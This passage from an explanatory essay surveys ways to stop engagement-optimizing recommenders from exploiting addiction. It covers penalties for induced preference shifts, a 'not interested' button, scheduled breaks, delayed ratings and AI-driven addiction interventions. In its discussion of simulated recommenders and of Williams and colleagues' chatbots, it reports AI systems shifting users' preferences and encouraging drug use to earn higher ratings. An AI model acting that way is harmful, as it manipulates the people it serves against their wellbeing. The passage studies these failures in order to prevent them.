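With the addiction models, the designer must also decide which part of the person to mark as delicate. The next table applies the method to the woman with the video app. It gives the long-run viewing time the optimizer would count, in minutes per evening, compared with 20 if the company leaves the app alone.

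| Marked as delicate | Better sessions | Sensitizing notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 29 |
| Learned value *V* | 18 | 29 |
| Wanting gain *κ* | 26 | 15 |
| Both | 18 | 15 |

If the designer protects only *κ*, the optimizer improves the sessions and sends no sensitizing notifications, which is presumably what the woman would choose. If the designer protects only *V*, the optimizer sends the notifications and doesn't improve the sessions. Protecting both keeps the optimizer from making an improvement she would enjoy. To protect only *κ*, the company would need separate estimates of *κ* and *V*, but visits depend on their product.

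Another problem is that experiments on real users cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, because nobody can observe what a person would have clicked on if the earlier posts had not changed her. Companies would have to rely on simulated users.

### Penalizing predicted shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues start by building such simulated users. They train a neural network on records of what a recommender offered and what people chose, then use it to predict how preferences would change under a different recommender. A company could make these predictions before releasing a new recommender.

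They also train recommenders with a penalty for unusual shifts. The objective adds up three scores for each item a user picks:

$$E_{\text{current}} + \nu_1 E_{\text{initial}} + \nu_2 E_{\text{random}}$$

Each *E* is the item's value to the user under one set of preferences. *E*_current uses the preferences the recommender has given them, and *E*_initial uses the ones they started with. *E*_random uses the ones they would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for natural change. The weights *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ set how much *E*_initial and *E*_random matter. An item scores well on all three only if the user would have valued it without the recommender's influence.

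The test used only simulated users. Users with certain preferences were easier to please, so a recommender could gain by shifting others toward those preferences. Without a penalty, a recommender that planned ahead pushed nearly all users to the same preferences.

| Engagement as judged by | One step ahead, no penalty | Planning ahead, no penalty | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
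| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty cut ordinary engagement by 30%, which a company would notice. The researchers trained the penalized recommender on all three scores, which partly explains its higher sum. More usefully, the method still worked when they trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of the true one. The sum was then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

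Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are more complex and that the method assumes a known rule for how preferences produce choices. That assumption matters for addiction because, with a standard choice rule, a model will treat a sensitized user's extra clicks as evidence that she values the content more. The random feed may not be a neutral baseline either, because it mixes good and bad items unpredictably. Rats found a cue more attractive when it brought food only half the time. If people respond similarly, the "natural" preferences used for comparison might include some sensitization.

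### A button and a break

Shirali models a listener who wants calm music but lingers on a singer's distracting songs. At first, the listener can steer the app only by refusing tempting songs and planning far enough ahead. Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and lets her tell the app she isn't interested. This makes it easier to send the message, because she can press the button and still accept some tempting songs.

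With the button, the number of recommendations she has to plan ahead is

$$\frac{r(b) - \big(\ell\, r(a) - c\big)}{r(b) - r(a)}$$

where *r(b)* and *r(a)* are the worth of calm and tempting music to her, *c* is the cost of pressing the button, and *ℓ* is the ratio of listening times. In the earlier example, calm songs held her for 4 minutes and tempting ones for 10, so *ℓ* is 0.4. With calm music worth 1, tempting music worth 0.8 and a cost of 0.02, she needs to plan 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5. If tempting music is worth 0.95, the number falls from 20 to about 13.

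These results come from a mathematical model with fixed interests, and Shirali did not test the button on users. The button also works only while the listener accepts fewer than 40% of the tempting songs. When a cue raised her *κ* to 1.5 in the earlier example, she accepted 68%, so a tempting song would average 6.8 minutes of listening and a calm one 4. Pressing the button would identify exactly what kind of listener she is, but an app that maximizes listening time would still play the singer. A button that removed the singer for the rest of the session would protect the listener better, because it wouldn't depend on what the app gains.

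Many platforms also let users schedule reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, ask when a platform should suggest a break unprompted. They use ecologists' equations for predators and prey, with a user's rate of visits as the predator and their interest as the prey. Good recommendations raise the rate while interest lasts, but heavy use depletes interest, and eventually visits collapse. Interest recovers during a break.

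If *β* is how strongly recommendations increase visits and *α* is how quickly visits decline without them, the best share of occasions on which to suggest a break is

$$p^{*} = \max\left\{1 - \frac{2\alpha}{\beta},\; 0\right\}$$

With *α* at 0.3 and *β* at 1, the platform should suggest a break 40% of the time, which raises the long-run rate of visits by 19%. If *α* is at least half of *β*, breaks don't help. The users most strongly affected by recommendations get the most breaks.

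Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method with real film ratings and simulated visits. The method raised the rate of visits by 5.98% compared with a recommender that never suggested breaks. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold did almost as well, at 5.74%, but only because the researchers picked the best threshold in hindsight, and a slightly lower one made things worse.

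Saig and Rosenfeld still measure success by engagement. They assume that long-term engagement and well-being are closely connected, but in the model of wanting, a sensitized user can keep visiting without enjoying it. Breaks might even make sensitization worse, as pauses between binges did in rats that took cocaine, though it is unknown whether anything similar happens with apps. A pause that weakens a habit is different from one that restores a user's appetite. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut back for three weeks, use stayed lower after the payments stopped. A platform that schedules breaks to maximize visits would have no reason to choose breaks that reduce later use.

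### Asking people later

A company could also wait, perhaps a week, before asking users whether an evening on the app was worth it, and reward the optimizer when they say yes. By then the notification that drew them in should no longer affect them, so their answer should be a better measure of whether they liked it than a return visit is. In the earlier comparison of two versions of an app, the version with better sessions got higher ratings.

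Delayed ratings are close to final reward, however, and like it they don't reveal when the standard by which people judge has changed. A man might rate an evening on the app by comparing it with his other evenings. If it is worth 0.6 to him and a typical evening with friends is worth 0.8, he says the app was a waste of time. After a year of heavy use he sees his friends less, and a typical evening without the app is worth 0.4. The app is no better, but he now honestly says it was worth it. An optimizer trained on his answers would get better ratings by making the rest of his life duller.

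In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, late ratings would still have favored the warm chatbots, despite the attachment they caused. Delayed surveys also miss the people who have quit, whose opinion of the app may be the most useful.

One remedy would be to ask users at the start what they want from the app, and to reward the optimizer only when a session both fits that answer and gets a good rating later. The man said at the start that he didn't want the app to replace his friends, so his later approval would not be enough. This is a rough version of ParetoUD with two judges, and it is just as cautious, so a listener who asked for no jazz would never get the chance to find out that she likes it.

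### Using the loop against a habit

An optimizer that can strengthen a habit could in principle also weaken one. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak et al., 2026) describes "just-in-time adaptive interventions", which use data from phones and wearable devices to offer support when someone needs it. Craving and self-control vary over the day, so a gambler may come close to relapsing between weekly appointments. A reinforcement learning system could try different kinds of support at different times and learn which ones help.

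The parts of this idea have better evidence than the whole. Eken and colleagues report that cognitive behavioral therapy and relapse-prevention training are effective, though hard to get, and that researchers have shown it is feasible to predict addiction risk from digital behavior. They also write that adaptive interventions improve engagement and make treatment more effective, but they list validation among the field's main challenges. Good results from therapy and accurate predictions do not show that an algorithm that learns when to intervene works better than a fixed schedule of reminders.

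The models of addiction suggest how such a system might work and how it might backfire. Suppose a woman's *κ* for her video app has risen to 1.5 while the app's learned value is still 0.6. If her alternative is a book worth 0.6, she opens the app on 82% of evenings. If the system finds something worth 0.9 to her, such as a call with a friend, and suggests it when her phone buzzes, the share falls to 50% even though her *κ* hasn't changed. But a message about gambling that arrives at a tense moment could itself be a cue that triggers the craving it was meant to prevent.

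The choice of reward matters here too. If the company trains the system on how often patients open the treatment app, it may learn to make them depend on the app instead. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots that learned from ratings encouraged drug use in users who rewarded them for it. A safer reward would be progress toward a goal the patient chose at the start, measured outside the app and for some time after the support ends.

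The unwilling addict would welcome such a system on most days and try to switch it off on the worst ones. Alice's assistant followed her later wishes, but a system that always ignored later wishes would trap anyone who had changed their mind for good reasons. A reasonable compromise is a delay, like the one built into most of the phone limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. In a treatment app, a request to stop could take effect the next day, when the craving has probably passed.
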